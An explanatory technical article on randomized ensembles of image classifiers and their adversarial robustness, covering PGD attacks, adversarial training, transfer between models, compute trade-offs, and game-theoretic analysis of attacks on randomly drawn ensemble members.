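# Randomized ensemble classifiers and adversarial robustness: running one randomly chosen member instead of all

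## Classifiers, ensembles and adversarial perturbations

A randomized ensemble is a set of trained classifiers, called members, that answers each query with the output of one member chosen at random. The question is when and by how much this random choice makes the system harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs than its best single member or a fixed combination of all its members.

### Scores, norms and budgets

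A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a number, called a class score, for each possible label. Its decision is the label with the highest score. Much of the work on randomized ensembles uses CIFAR-10, a public set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), so a classifier f for this set maps a point x in a 3,072-dimensional space to ten scores. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one and preserves their order. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant also preserves their order, which matters when measuring robustness.

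An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x such that the classifier's highest score at x + δ belongs to a label other than the correct one, y. Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between x and x + δ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use.

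*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used public leaderboard of robust models, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Colour values run from 0 to 255 before being rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image simultaneously, each by up to 8 steps in either direction. The ℓ2 budget allows a little over 2 steps per value if spread evenly over the image, but the attacker could instead use all of it to shift a single value by half its range.

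Researchers choose these limits so that the correct label should stay the same. The limits are a laboratory convention. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but they argue that a classifier that fails under such narrow limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

With a budget fixed, the adversarial risk of a classifier is its expected error rate when every input receives the worst perturbation the budget allows:

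adversarial risk = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{the decision at x + δ is not y} ]

The indicator 1{·} equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Attackers search for the worst perturbation using a loss, a smooth substitute for classification error. The error itself is either present or absent, so it does not show which way to change the input. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, which grows as that probability shrinks.

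Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs this loss in small steps. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget around the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values, with the classifier's own weights held still. Under an ℓ∞ limit only the sign of each entry in the gradient counts: the attacker moves every value by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss. Then comes the projection, which returns any value that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range. One round is

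δ ← clip( δ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

and the attacker repeats it for a set number of rounds. Take a colour value of 120 and a budget of 8, so that the value may lie anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 117 and the gradient favours an increase every time, five steps of 2 bring it to 127. The sixth would bring it to 129, and the projection puts it back at 128. Under an ℓ2 limit the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it has grown longer than ε. An older and cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε and stops.

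Computing that gradient requires the classifier's weights. A white-box attacker knows these and everything else about the system. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and has at most limited access, such as a fixed number of queries that return a label or a set of probabilities.

PGD also supplies the best-tested defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of a robust classifier with weights θ as a problem with two layers:

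min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Adversarial training approximates this by alternating between the two. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images instead of the originals. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies the weight update by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not hold exactly for neural networks, and PGD finds the worst perturbation only approximately, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in the experiments.

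Adversarial training takes more computing time than normal training and lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven PGD steps for every batch, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through the network. Their wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

### Why a measured figure can only be too high

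With ε = 8/255, the one-step attack reduced that adversarially trained network's accuracy to 56.1%, PGD with seven steps reduced it to 50.0%, and PGD with twenty steps reduced it to 45.8%. Robust accuracy is the share of images for which no successful perturbation exists within the budget. Accuracy under any one attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because it counts an image as robust whenever that attack fails, even if a better attack would succeed. Computing robust accuracy exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard under norm limits even for networks with a single layer.

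Croce and Hein (2020) showed how loose the bound can get when they re-tested more than 50 published models in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They traced PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to one, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. For one published defence, they divided all the scores by a constant, which changed none of the classifier's decisions but let PGD succeed on many images where it had failed before.

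Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses; a third searches for the smallest perturbation that works; the fourth is a black-box attack that only needs to query the model. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but two of the models (all but one in a version that needs slightly more computation), and for 13 of them the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. AutoAttack has been the usual test since, though it too gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that it offers no way to check how close it is to the worst case, so a high score may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. They also object to testing at a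 single ε, because the accuracy curves of two models can cross as ε grows.

Single networks have improved a good deal since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the 98 models, published between 2018 and 2024, on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%, and the best model scored 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead gives first place on that leaderboard to the network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which reached 74%. Measured accuracy also depends on the attack. *MeanSparse* (2024), the source of Bunzel's top network, reports 78.21% for it under 50-step PGD, about three points higher than under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from their scaling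 laws that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that people would do no better, since some perturbations within the budget alter an image so much that its original label no longer fits.

Those leaders are very large networks. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network, PreActResNet-18, had a robust accuracy of 46.95% under AutoAttack after adversarial training with ten-step PGD, and only 22.29% when the budget doubled to 16/255. Most experiments on randomized ensembles also use small networks. For example, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) used networks from ResNet-20 to WideResNet-28-4. A robust accuracy of 45 or 50% is ordinary for a small network, and a gain of a few points at that size is weak evidence about the 75% models.

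The leaderboard also does not allow a direct comparison, because its rules exclude randomized classifiers. Croce and colleagues gave two reasons for excluding them. A randomized classifier may give different outputs for the same input, so robust accuracy needs a new definition. The noise in its gradients also weakens the standard attacks without necessarily making the classifier harder to fool.

### Ensembles and transfer

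A deterministic ensemble runs every member on the input and combines the outputs by a fixed rule. The commonest rule adds the scores: with members f₁ to f_M the ensemble computes

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_M(x)

and answers with the label whose total is highest, sometimes after giving the members unequal weights. If one member scores an image 3.0 for cat and 1.0 for dog, and a second scores it 1.0 for cat and 1.5 for dog, the totals are 4.0 and 2.5 and the answer is cat. Other rules exist; *ATHENA* (2020), a defence that trains each member on a differently transformed copy of the data, can take a majority vote or combine the members' probabilities. All of them require a full run of every member, so an ensemble of M equally large networks needs M times the floating-point operations (FLOPs) of one.

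People still use ensembles because they hope the members will make different mistakes. Suppose a perturbation has a 30% chance of fooling each member, independently of the others. A majority vote then fails 21.6% of the time with three members, 16.3% with five, and 7.8% with eleven. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that under independence the chance that the vote fails falls exponentially as members are added, and that a similar bound holds when the correlation between members is weak. If the members always failed together, the vote would fail 30% of the time regardless of how many there were.

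Neural networks trained for the same task are close to that second case because a perturbation made against one classifier tends to fool another, a property called transfer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes transfer between networks of different design, and even between neural networks and quite different kinds of classifier. Transfer also lets black-box attackers, who have no access to the target's internals, build a perturbation on a model of their own and send it to the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports such attacks on commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

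Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on the network already described. Seven-step PGD run directly against it cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Perturbations made against a separately trained copy caused about three fifths of that drop, lowering accuracy to 64.2%. Those made against a copy without adversarial training lowered it only to 86.0%. Transfer thus depends heavily on which two models are involved, and it can be much stronger than this. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes an experiment with text classifiers in which perturbations that always fooled one network also fooled two others, of different design, 84.9% and 90.2% of the time.

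Combining models that share weaknesses may not improve robustness. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, three ways of combining classifiers averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on the robustness test set, below that of some individual models. The calculation with independent failures also leaves out an advantage that a white-box attacker has. The sum F is a single classifier with a gradient, so the attacker can apply PGD to it unchanged and search for the perturbation that does the most harm to the total. The attacker doesn't need to fool every member. If the correct label leads by 2 in one member and by 1 in another, a perturbation that turns the first lead into a deficit of 1.5 is enough, even if it leaves the second member's lead unchanged.

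Many training methods try to make ensemble members differ from one another. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) encourages them to differ in how they score the labels they do not choose, and gradient alignment loss (GAL) makes their gradients point in different directions, so that a step which harms one member does less to the next. Stronger attacks later broke both methods, as Dbouk and Shanbhag recount. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already broken three defences built from several components by designing attacks against the whole combination. Making members robust can also conflict with making them different. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that limiting how fast each member's output can change with its input made the members individually more robust but less diverse, and attacks transferred between them more often.

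Adversarial examples can still transfer between members under random selection, but a white-box attacker no longer knows which member will answer. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule of security, a defence should work even when the attacker knows everything about it except a small, replaceable secret such as a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues count randomness chosen afresh for each query as a legitimate secret, provided the attacker knows its distribution. For a randomized ensemble, this means the attacker knows every member and the probability of drawing each.

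## How one member is chosen for each query, and what that saves

A randomized ensemble has M trained members, f₁ to f_M, with fixed sampling probabilities α₁ to α_M that add up to one. For each query x, the system draws an index i with probability αᵢ, runs only member fᵢ on x, and returns the label with the highest score.

A computer can make the draw with one random number between 0 and 1. Take three members with sampling probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A number below 0.5 selects f₁, a number from 0.5 up to 0.8 selects f₂, and anything higher selects f₃. Suppose f₁ and f₂ label a certain photograph cat, while f₃ labels it dog. The ensemble returns cat with probability 0.8 and dog with probability 0.2, so two queries with the same photograph receive different labels 32% of the time. In general,

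P(the answer at x is label c) = Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ answers c at x}

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, define a randomized classifier as a function from an input to a probability distribution over labels. The system samples its answer from that distribution. An ordinary classifier is the special case where one label has probability 1. The error on a single input is the probability of sampling a wrong label, which is 0.2 for the photograph if it shows a cat.

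In a randomized ensemble, the size of one member's scores has no effect on the other members' answers. Suppose f₁ and f₂ each score the photograph 3 for cat and 1 for dog, and f₃ scores it 1 for cat and 9 for dog. A deterministic ensemble that adds the scores gets 7 for cat and 11 for dog, so it answers dog every time. The randomized ensemble answers cat 80% of the time, because f₃ is chosen only 20% of the time, however large its scores are.

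### Why the draw must be independent and unpredictable

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) require that the index be independent of the input, since otherwise an attacker could tamper with the choice. If a system picked the member by a fixed formula, such as the remainder when the sum of all the colour values is divided by M, it would be a deterministic classifier, even though the choice would look haphazard to a user. An attacker who knew the formula could work out which member would answer any altered image, and would only need a perturbation that selects a certain member and also fools it.

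The attacker must also be unable to predict the draw. An attacker who knew which member would run next could attack that member alone, and the ensemble's robust accuracy would fall to the weighted average of its members' own robust accuracies, which is never higher than the best member's. An attacker who could also choose when to send the query could lower accuracy further by waiting until a weak member was due to run.

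Most software calculates its random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, explain that such generators start from a number called a seed, and that the same seed always produces the same sequence. Anyone who learns a generator's internal state can compute the numbers that follow. This is true of the default generators in NumPy, a common library for numerical computing, and PyTorch, a library for neural networks. The designers of PyTorch's generator deliberately weakened its cipher to make it faster.

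Dahiya and colleagues also showed that an attacker who changes one in every 64 bits of the generator's output can cause a network's certified robustness to be misstated by a factor of up to 81. The randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect the change. They attacked randomized smoothing, a different defence described below, but a randomized ensemble depends on its generator just as much. Cryptographic generators, which combine a hardware source with a calculated one, are harder to predict. Their overhead is hardly an obstacle here, since a draw among four equally likely members uses only two random bits.

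### Noise injection, expert routing and randomized smoothing

Noise injection, another defence that uses randomness, keeps a single network and adds fresh random noise to its input or weights on each run. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) treats this separately from mixtures, which it defines as discrete probability measures on a finite set of classifiers. A randomized ensemble is a mixture in this sense. Because it has a finite number of members, M, an attacker can compute their average behaviour exactly. Gaussian noise gives infinitely many possible versions of the network, so the attacker has to estimate the average from samples.

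Noise injection does come with a guarantee that a randomized ensemble lacks. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, Pinot and colleagues prove that a perturbation of ℓ2 norm ε can change the probability of any label by at most

2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For ε = 0.5 the limit is 68 percentage points when σ is 0.25 and 38 points when σ is 0.5. More noise therefore gives a tighter limit, though it also makes the image harder to classify. In a randomized ensemble, a tiny perturbation that happens to fool every member takes the probability of the correct label from one to zero.

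A mixture of experts also contains several networks, but another network, the gate, sets each expert's contribution based on the input, which the independence condition rules out. Under hard gating, only one or a few experts run, so the compute can be as low as in a randomized ensemble, plus what the gate uses. Under soft gating, all of them run. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025), in *Divided We Fall*, built a soft-gated defence from nine ResNet-18 networks, one trained on unaltered images, four on FGSM perturbations and four on PGD perturbations. Its inference compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of experts. Its outputs are deterministic, and a white-box attacker can compute gradients through the gate and the experts together, as Meymani and Razavi-Far did in their tests.

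Randomized smoothing starts from the same noisy network as noise injection, but uses it to build a new classifier, a distinction drawn in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019). The system runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most frequent label. If the most frequent label has probability p_A under the noise and the next has p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

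R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. With two labels and σ = 0.25, certifying the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 requires the top label to win 97.7% of the noisy runs.

According to Dahiya and colleagues, randomized smoothing needs about 100,000 runs of a network to certify a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence. For a network that needs 81 million FLOPs per run, that comes to 8.1 trillion FLOPs for one image. *CEAR* (2026) extends smoothing to ensembles by smoothing every network in them, and its classifier abstains when the runs leave too little confidence for a certificate. A randomized ensemble needs only one run to give its answer, but it doesn't provide a certificate.

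An ensemble can also run several randomly chosen members per query, rather than one or all of them. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train each member on a different subset of the input features and draw k members at random for each query. This requires k runs per query, and the number of possible groups grows quickly (ten members give 120 groups of three). They tested the method on synthetic data against a black-box attacker who sees only labels and tries to use as few queries as possible. Because this setting is very different from a white-box attack on an image network, the results provide little evidence about whether larger groups would help there.

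### Compute, storage and training

Running one member instead of all mainly saves compute at inference. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) compared randomized and deterministic ensembles of four members on CIFAR-10 and found that their robust accuracy was within about half a percentage point. The figures below are FLOPs per query and clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images.

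| Network | FLOPs, randomized | FLOPs, deterministic | Clean accuracy, randomized | Clean accuracy, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 81 million | 324 million | 75.95% | 76.96% |
| MobileNetV1 | 312 million | 1.2 billion | 79.54% | 80.14% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.1 billion | 4.4 billion | 83.54% | 85.07% |

A randomized ensemble of M equally large members always needs 1/M of the FLOPs of the deterministic one, and adding members does not increase the compute per query. Storage does grow with M, because any member may be chosen and the system must keep the weights of all of them. Both kinds of ensemble therefore take M times the storage of a single network. The randomized one also stores its sampling probabilities, which are only M numbers.

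Training takes no less computation either, and can take more than M separate runs. Dbouk and Shanbhag train the members in sequence. Each new member starts from the weights of the previous one and trains on perturbations made against the whole ensemble so far, itself included. Each attack step on an ensemble of m members needs a forward and a backward pass through all m. If four members are trained for equally long, the attacks therefore take about 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 times the computation they take for a single network, compared with 4 times for four networks trained independently. Training happens once, while the saving at inference recurs with every query, so the method is better suited to systems that answer many queries.

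Dbouk and Shanbhag noted in 2022 that the computation per query is constant only if all members have the same architecture. Otherwise, the expected computation is the average across members, weighted by their sampling probabilities. If the three networks in the table formed one ensemble with sampling probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a query would need about 354 million FLOPs on average, against 1.5 billion for running all three. But one query in five would need 1.1 billion. A device that must answer within a fixed time, such as a camera in a vehicle, has to be fast enough for the largest member, so the low average saves energy but doesn't allow a slower processor. Members that need different amounts of computation also take different amounts of time, so a black-box attacker who timed the answers could tell which member gave each one.

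### Loading weights and batching queries

FLOPs count arithmetic but not the time it takes to move weights into the processor's fast memory. A member with ten million 32-bit weights occupies 40 megabytes, so four occupy 160. Switching between members takes little time if the fast memory holds all four. If it holds only one, the system has to load new weights whenever the draw changes, which happens on 75% of queries with four equally likely members. A single network avoids this delay. A deterministic ensemble would spend even more time loading weights on the same device, because it would have to load at least three members for every query.

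A deterministic ensemble can run its members in parallel on separate processors, so it takes about as long to answer as a single member. In that case, random selection reduces the hardware and energy needed more than it reduces latency.

Drawing a member at random for each query can also make batching less efficient. Graphics processors get much of their speed from passing many inputs through the same weights at once. If a server collects 128 queries and draws a member for each, four equally likely members receive about 32 queries apiece. The total arithmetic is the same as for one network on 128 images, but the server does it in four smaller batches, which may use the processor less fully. The loss is greatest when the server collects only a few queries. Four queries, for example, will use 2.7 different members on average, which removes most of the benefit of batching.

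The server could instead draw one member for the whole batch. Each query's chance of reaching each member stays the same, so the expected accuracy does not change. But the errors become linked. If an attacker sends the same perturbation in all 128 images, either all of them reach a member it fools or none do. Keeping the same member for longer is more dangerous, because an attacker could send a few test images, work out from the answers which member is in use, and then attack only that one.

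### Random numerical precision

Some researchers have tried to avoid storing several networks by deriving all the members from one. One way is quantization, which means rounding a network's weights and intermediate values to fewer bits, for example 4 or 8 instead of 32. Each number of bits, or precision, gives a slightly different classifier. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports that when an adversarially trained network is rounded to different precisions after training, perturbations made at one precision transfer poorly to the others. Its defence picks a precision at random for each query, and also varies the precision during training. This is a randomized ensemble whose members share one set of weights. To run it efficiently, a processor needs arithmetic units that can change precision between queries, and chip designers have proposed an accelerator for that purpose.

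Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier ways for networks with switchable precision to store their shared weights. One stores the full 32-bit weights, which keeps accuracy higher. The other stores only 8-bit integers, which take a quarter of the space but lose some accuracy because the precisions have to share their rounding parameters. Even the 32-bit version takes only a quarter of the storage of four separate 32-bit networks.

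The members of such an ensemble can be very similar, which limits the benefit of choosing one at random. *Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier paper about a network that runs at five precisions, measured accuracy when an attack targets one precision and the network runs at another. A one-step attack on the 4-bit version left accuracy at 72.9% at 4 bits, 74.3% at 8 bits and 81.2% at 1 bit. Accuracy under this attack averaged 76.5% across all five precisions, the lowest average for an attack on any single precision. The best fixed precision, 1 bit, had 75.7% accuracy when attacked directly. A uniform random choice therefore gains less than one percentage point over always running at 1 bit, and an attack designed against all five precisions at once might remove that gain. These results are a rough guide at best because the test used a single small step of 0.007.

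Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) show in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* that adversarial patches, which change a small region of the image drastically instead of changing every pixel a little, also transfer between precisions. On CIFAR-10, a patch made against a 32-bit ResNet-20 fooled a 32-bit ResNet-56 on 84.2% of images and a 2-bit ResNet-56 on 75.2%. Transfer was weaker on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where success rates fell from 96–100% at full precision to 50–66% at 2 bits. Guesmi and colleagues rate random precision as strong against small changes to every pixel and weak against patches. They also find that coarse rounding distorts the gradients that attacks rely on, so some of the apparent resistance at low precision may come from attacks failing to find perturbations that exist.

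### Lower clean accuracy and unrepeatable answers

Running one member instead of all saves compute but lowers clean accuracy. On unaltered images, a randomized ensemble's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, weighted by the sampling probabilities. Members with clean accuracies of 80, 78 and 75% and sampling probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 78.4%, and no choice of probabilities can raise this above the best member's 80%. A deterministic ensemble can be more accurate than its best member when the members make different mistakes, but a randomized ensemble gains nothing from those differences. If every member misclassifies 30% of images, so does the randomized ensemble.

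In the table above, the deterministic ensembles lead by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points in clean accuracy. That gap only loosely measures what voting contributes, because Dbouk and Shanbhag trained the two kinds of ensemble with different algorithms. A better estimate comes from their test of a ResNet-18 ensemble trained for deterministic use. Adding all four members' scores gave 85.07% clean accuracy, while drawing one member at random gave 83.13%, a loss of almost two points.

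Choosing a member at random also makes the classifier less repeatable. A patient who submits the same medical scan twice may get two diagnoses, and an engineer who investigates a wrong answer may be unable to reproduce it. Recording which member was drawn lets the engineer run it again and get the same label, but the patient may still get two diagnoses. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that critical decisions call for a classifier that always gives the same input the same label. It also proves that fixing enough random draws in advance and using them for every input can turn a classifier with random noise into a deterministic one of similar robustness. Doing the same with a randomized ensemble would mean running several members on each query, which gives up the saving in compute.

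An operator could get repeatable answers while running only one member per query by using a secret key to compute the member's index from the input. The same image would then always go to the same member, and an attacker without the key could not predict which one. But a perturbed image that fooled the classifier once would fool it every time, whereas it may fail on the next attempt if the member is chosen at random for each query.

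## What an attacker must defeat when the member is drawn at random

The operator of a randomized ensemble first chooses the members f₁ to f_M and their sampling probabilities. The attacker, who knows all of these, takes an input x with correct label y and submits x + δ. The system draws a member only after receiving x + δ, then runs it. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a white-box threat model in which the only restriction is that the attacker neither knows nor controls the randomness behind an answer.

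Against one classifier, a perturbation either works or doesn't. Against a randomized ensemble it works with some probability, namely the total sampling probability of the members it fools. With four equally likely members, that is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The adversarial risk averages, over all inputs, the highest such probability that the budget allows:

adversarial risk = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

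Here fᵢ(x + δ) is the label that member i gives. With one member, the formula reduces to the one for an ordinary classifier. The formula gives the long-run error rate when the attacker gets one attempt per input, so it does not cover the easier task of resending an image until an attempt succeeds.

### What hiding the draw is worth

In the formula the maximum stands outside the sum, so a single δ has to serve against every member. An attacker who saw the draw first could prepare a separate perturbation for each member and use the one that fits. The maximum would then move inside the sum:

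risk with a visible draw = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ Σᵢ αᵢ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y} ] = Σᵢ αᵢηᵢ

where ηᵢ is the adversarial risk of member i on its own. This is the weighted average mentioned earlier for an attacker who can predict the draw. Hiding the draw can never raise the risk above it, because an attacker who sees the draw could always ignore it and submit the same δ regardless. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this for any random mixture of classifiers, including mixtures of infinitely many.

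The two risks differ only because of inputs where the attacker can fool several members, but not all of them with the same perturbation. Such an input is called a matching-pennies point, after a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose choice the opponent can predict always loses.

Dbouk and Shanbhag list five cases that cover every input to a two-member ensemble. The table shows the error that the best attack produces in each case.

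| What perturbations within the budget can do | Error, hidden draw | Error, visible draw |
|---|---|---|
| Fool f₁ or f₂, but never both at once | the larger of α₁ and α₂ | 1 |
| Fool both at once | 1 | 1 |
| Fool f₁ only | α₁ | α₁ |
| Fool f₂ only | α₂ | α₂ |
| Fool neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the five cases make up 10, 30, 10, 10 and 40% of inputs, in that order, and the members are equally likely to be drawn. Each member alone then has an adversarial risk of 50%, and so does the ensemble if the attacker sees the draw. Hiding the draw lowers the ensemble's risk to 45%. The whole gain comes from the first row, where half the attacks now fail because they target the member that wasn't drawn. When the members have different adversarial risks, the ensemble may improve on their average without improving on the best member. The next section works out when it improves on both.

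### One summed function or a set of members

Against a deterministic ensemble, the attacker runs ordinary PGD on the summed score F and only has to find a δ for which some wrong label scores higher than the true label y at x + δ.

A randomized ensemble has no common decision boundary, so the attacker looks for one perturbation that fools members with the greatest combined sampling probability. For an ensemble of M members, Dbouk and Shanbhag describe each perturbation with a list of M zeros and ones, with a one for every member it fools. Perturbations with the same list produce the same expected error, so the infinitely many perturbations within the budget fall into at most 2ᴹ groups, which is 16 for four members and more than a million for twenty. Usually only some of the lists are achievable at a given input.

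The sets of members that a single perturbation can fool depend on the members and the input. The sampling probabilities affect only the error rate that results from fooling each set. Suppose that one perturbation fools f₁ alone, another fools both f₂ and f₃, and none within the budget fools f₁ together with either of the others. If the sampling probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, an attacker who targets the likeliest member gets an error rate of 40%, when fooling the other two would give 60%. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, fooling f₁ alone is the better choice.

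An attacker can easily check a perturbation δ by running all M members on x + δ. Finding an effective one is harder because, as with a single classifier, the gradient of the error is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore has to use a substitute loss or search the groups of members in some other way.

### A worked example with two linear members

Take inputs that consist of two numbers, u₁ and u₂, with two possible labels, +1 and −1. Each member answers +1 when its score is positive and −1 when it is negative:

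f₁ = u₁ + 0.9

f₂ = u₂ + 0.9

The input x is the origin, its correct label is +1, and the attacker's budget is 1 in the ℓ2 norm. Both members score 0.9 at x and classify it correctly. If the attacker moves u₁ to −1, the score of f₁ falls to −0.1 and f₁ misclassifies the input, but f₂ still scores 0.9. Moving u₂ to −1 instead makes f₂ misclassify the input and leaves f₁ unaffected. The attacker can therefore defeat either member when that member runs alone.

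To fool both members, the attacker has to bring both coordinates below −0.9. The shortest perturbation that does this has length √(0.9² + 0.9²), about 1.27, which is over the budget. If the two members are equally likely to be drawn, the best possible attack therefore causes an error half the time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) motivates randomized classifiers with a picture of such a configuration, in which the attacker fails with probability one half whichever attack it selects.

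The deterministic ensemble does better still. Its sum is

F = u₁ + u₂ + 1.8

which falls fastest along the diagonal, where both coordinates decrease equally. A perturbation of length 1 in that direction lowers F by √2, or about 1.41, and leaves it at 0.39. No allowed perturbation makes the sum negative, so the deterministic ensemble always answers correctly. (A gradient attack on the two members' average loss can follow the same diagonal and fool neither of them, which later turned out to matter a great deal for published robustness figures.)

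Rescaling one member's scores can reverse the order. Multiplying the score of f₁ by ten changes none of its answers, so the risk of each member and of the randomized ensemble stays the same, but the sum becomes 10u₁ + u₂ + 9.9. A perturbation of length 1 can lower this sum by √101, about 10.05, which takes it to −0.15 at x. The deterministic ensemble now fails at x whenever it is attacked, while the randomized one still fails only half the time. The comparison therefore depends on the scale of each member's scores as well as on where its boundary lies.

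Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the adversarial risk of a randomized ensemble never exceeds that of its worst member, a guarantee that doesn't hold for deterministic ensembles that add their members' scores. Suppose an attacker can fool f₁ on 30% of inputs and f₂ on a different 30%. Choosing between them with equal probability gives a risk of 30%. The sum could fail on as many as 60% of inputs, if the fooled member's score always outweighs the other's. They add that this doesn't make deterministic ensembles inherently more vulnerable.

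### When the attacker should randomize too

An attacker gains nothing by randomizing when the sampling probabilities are fixed and known. Choosing at random among several perturbations gives the average of their expected errors, and the best of them does at least as well as that average. Randomizing can help if the attacker has to move first and the defender can respond.

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, study that case as a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. A learner picks a classifier from a finite set and an attacker picks a perturbation within the budget. Either may choose at random, and the payoff to the attacker is the expected error on one labelled input. They define the optimal attack as the probability distribution q over perturbations that achieves

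max over q of min over i of E_{δ∼q} [ 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

The attacker commits to q, and the learner replies with the member that q fools least often. In the two-member example, an attacker who commits to a single perturbation achieves nothing, because the learner uses the other member. An attacker who tosses a fair coin between moving u₁ to −1 and moving u₂ to −1 makes each member fail half the time, so the learner's error rate is one half whichever member it uses. The error rate is the same when the learner moves first and commits to equal sampling probabilities. In general, moving first in such games is no disadvantage if both sides play optimally and may randomize.

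Perdomo and Singer solve a separate game for each input, so the learner's best probabilities can change from one input to the next, whereas a randomized ensemble uses the same probabilities for every input. The average value of these games over inputs is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial risk of any randomized ensemble of the same members.

Perdomo and Singer compute q with a standard method called multiplicative weights. It starts with equal weights on the members and finds the perturbation that fools the set of members with the greatest total weight. It then lowers the weights of those members and repeats. After many rounds, q picks uniformly from the perturbations found. In the two-member example, the search finds a perturbation that fools f₁ in one round and one that fools f₂ in the next, which produces the fair coin. The proof requires 644 rounds to come within 0.1 of the game's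 value with five members, but their experiments used 30.

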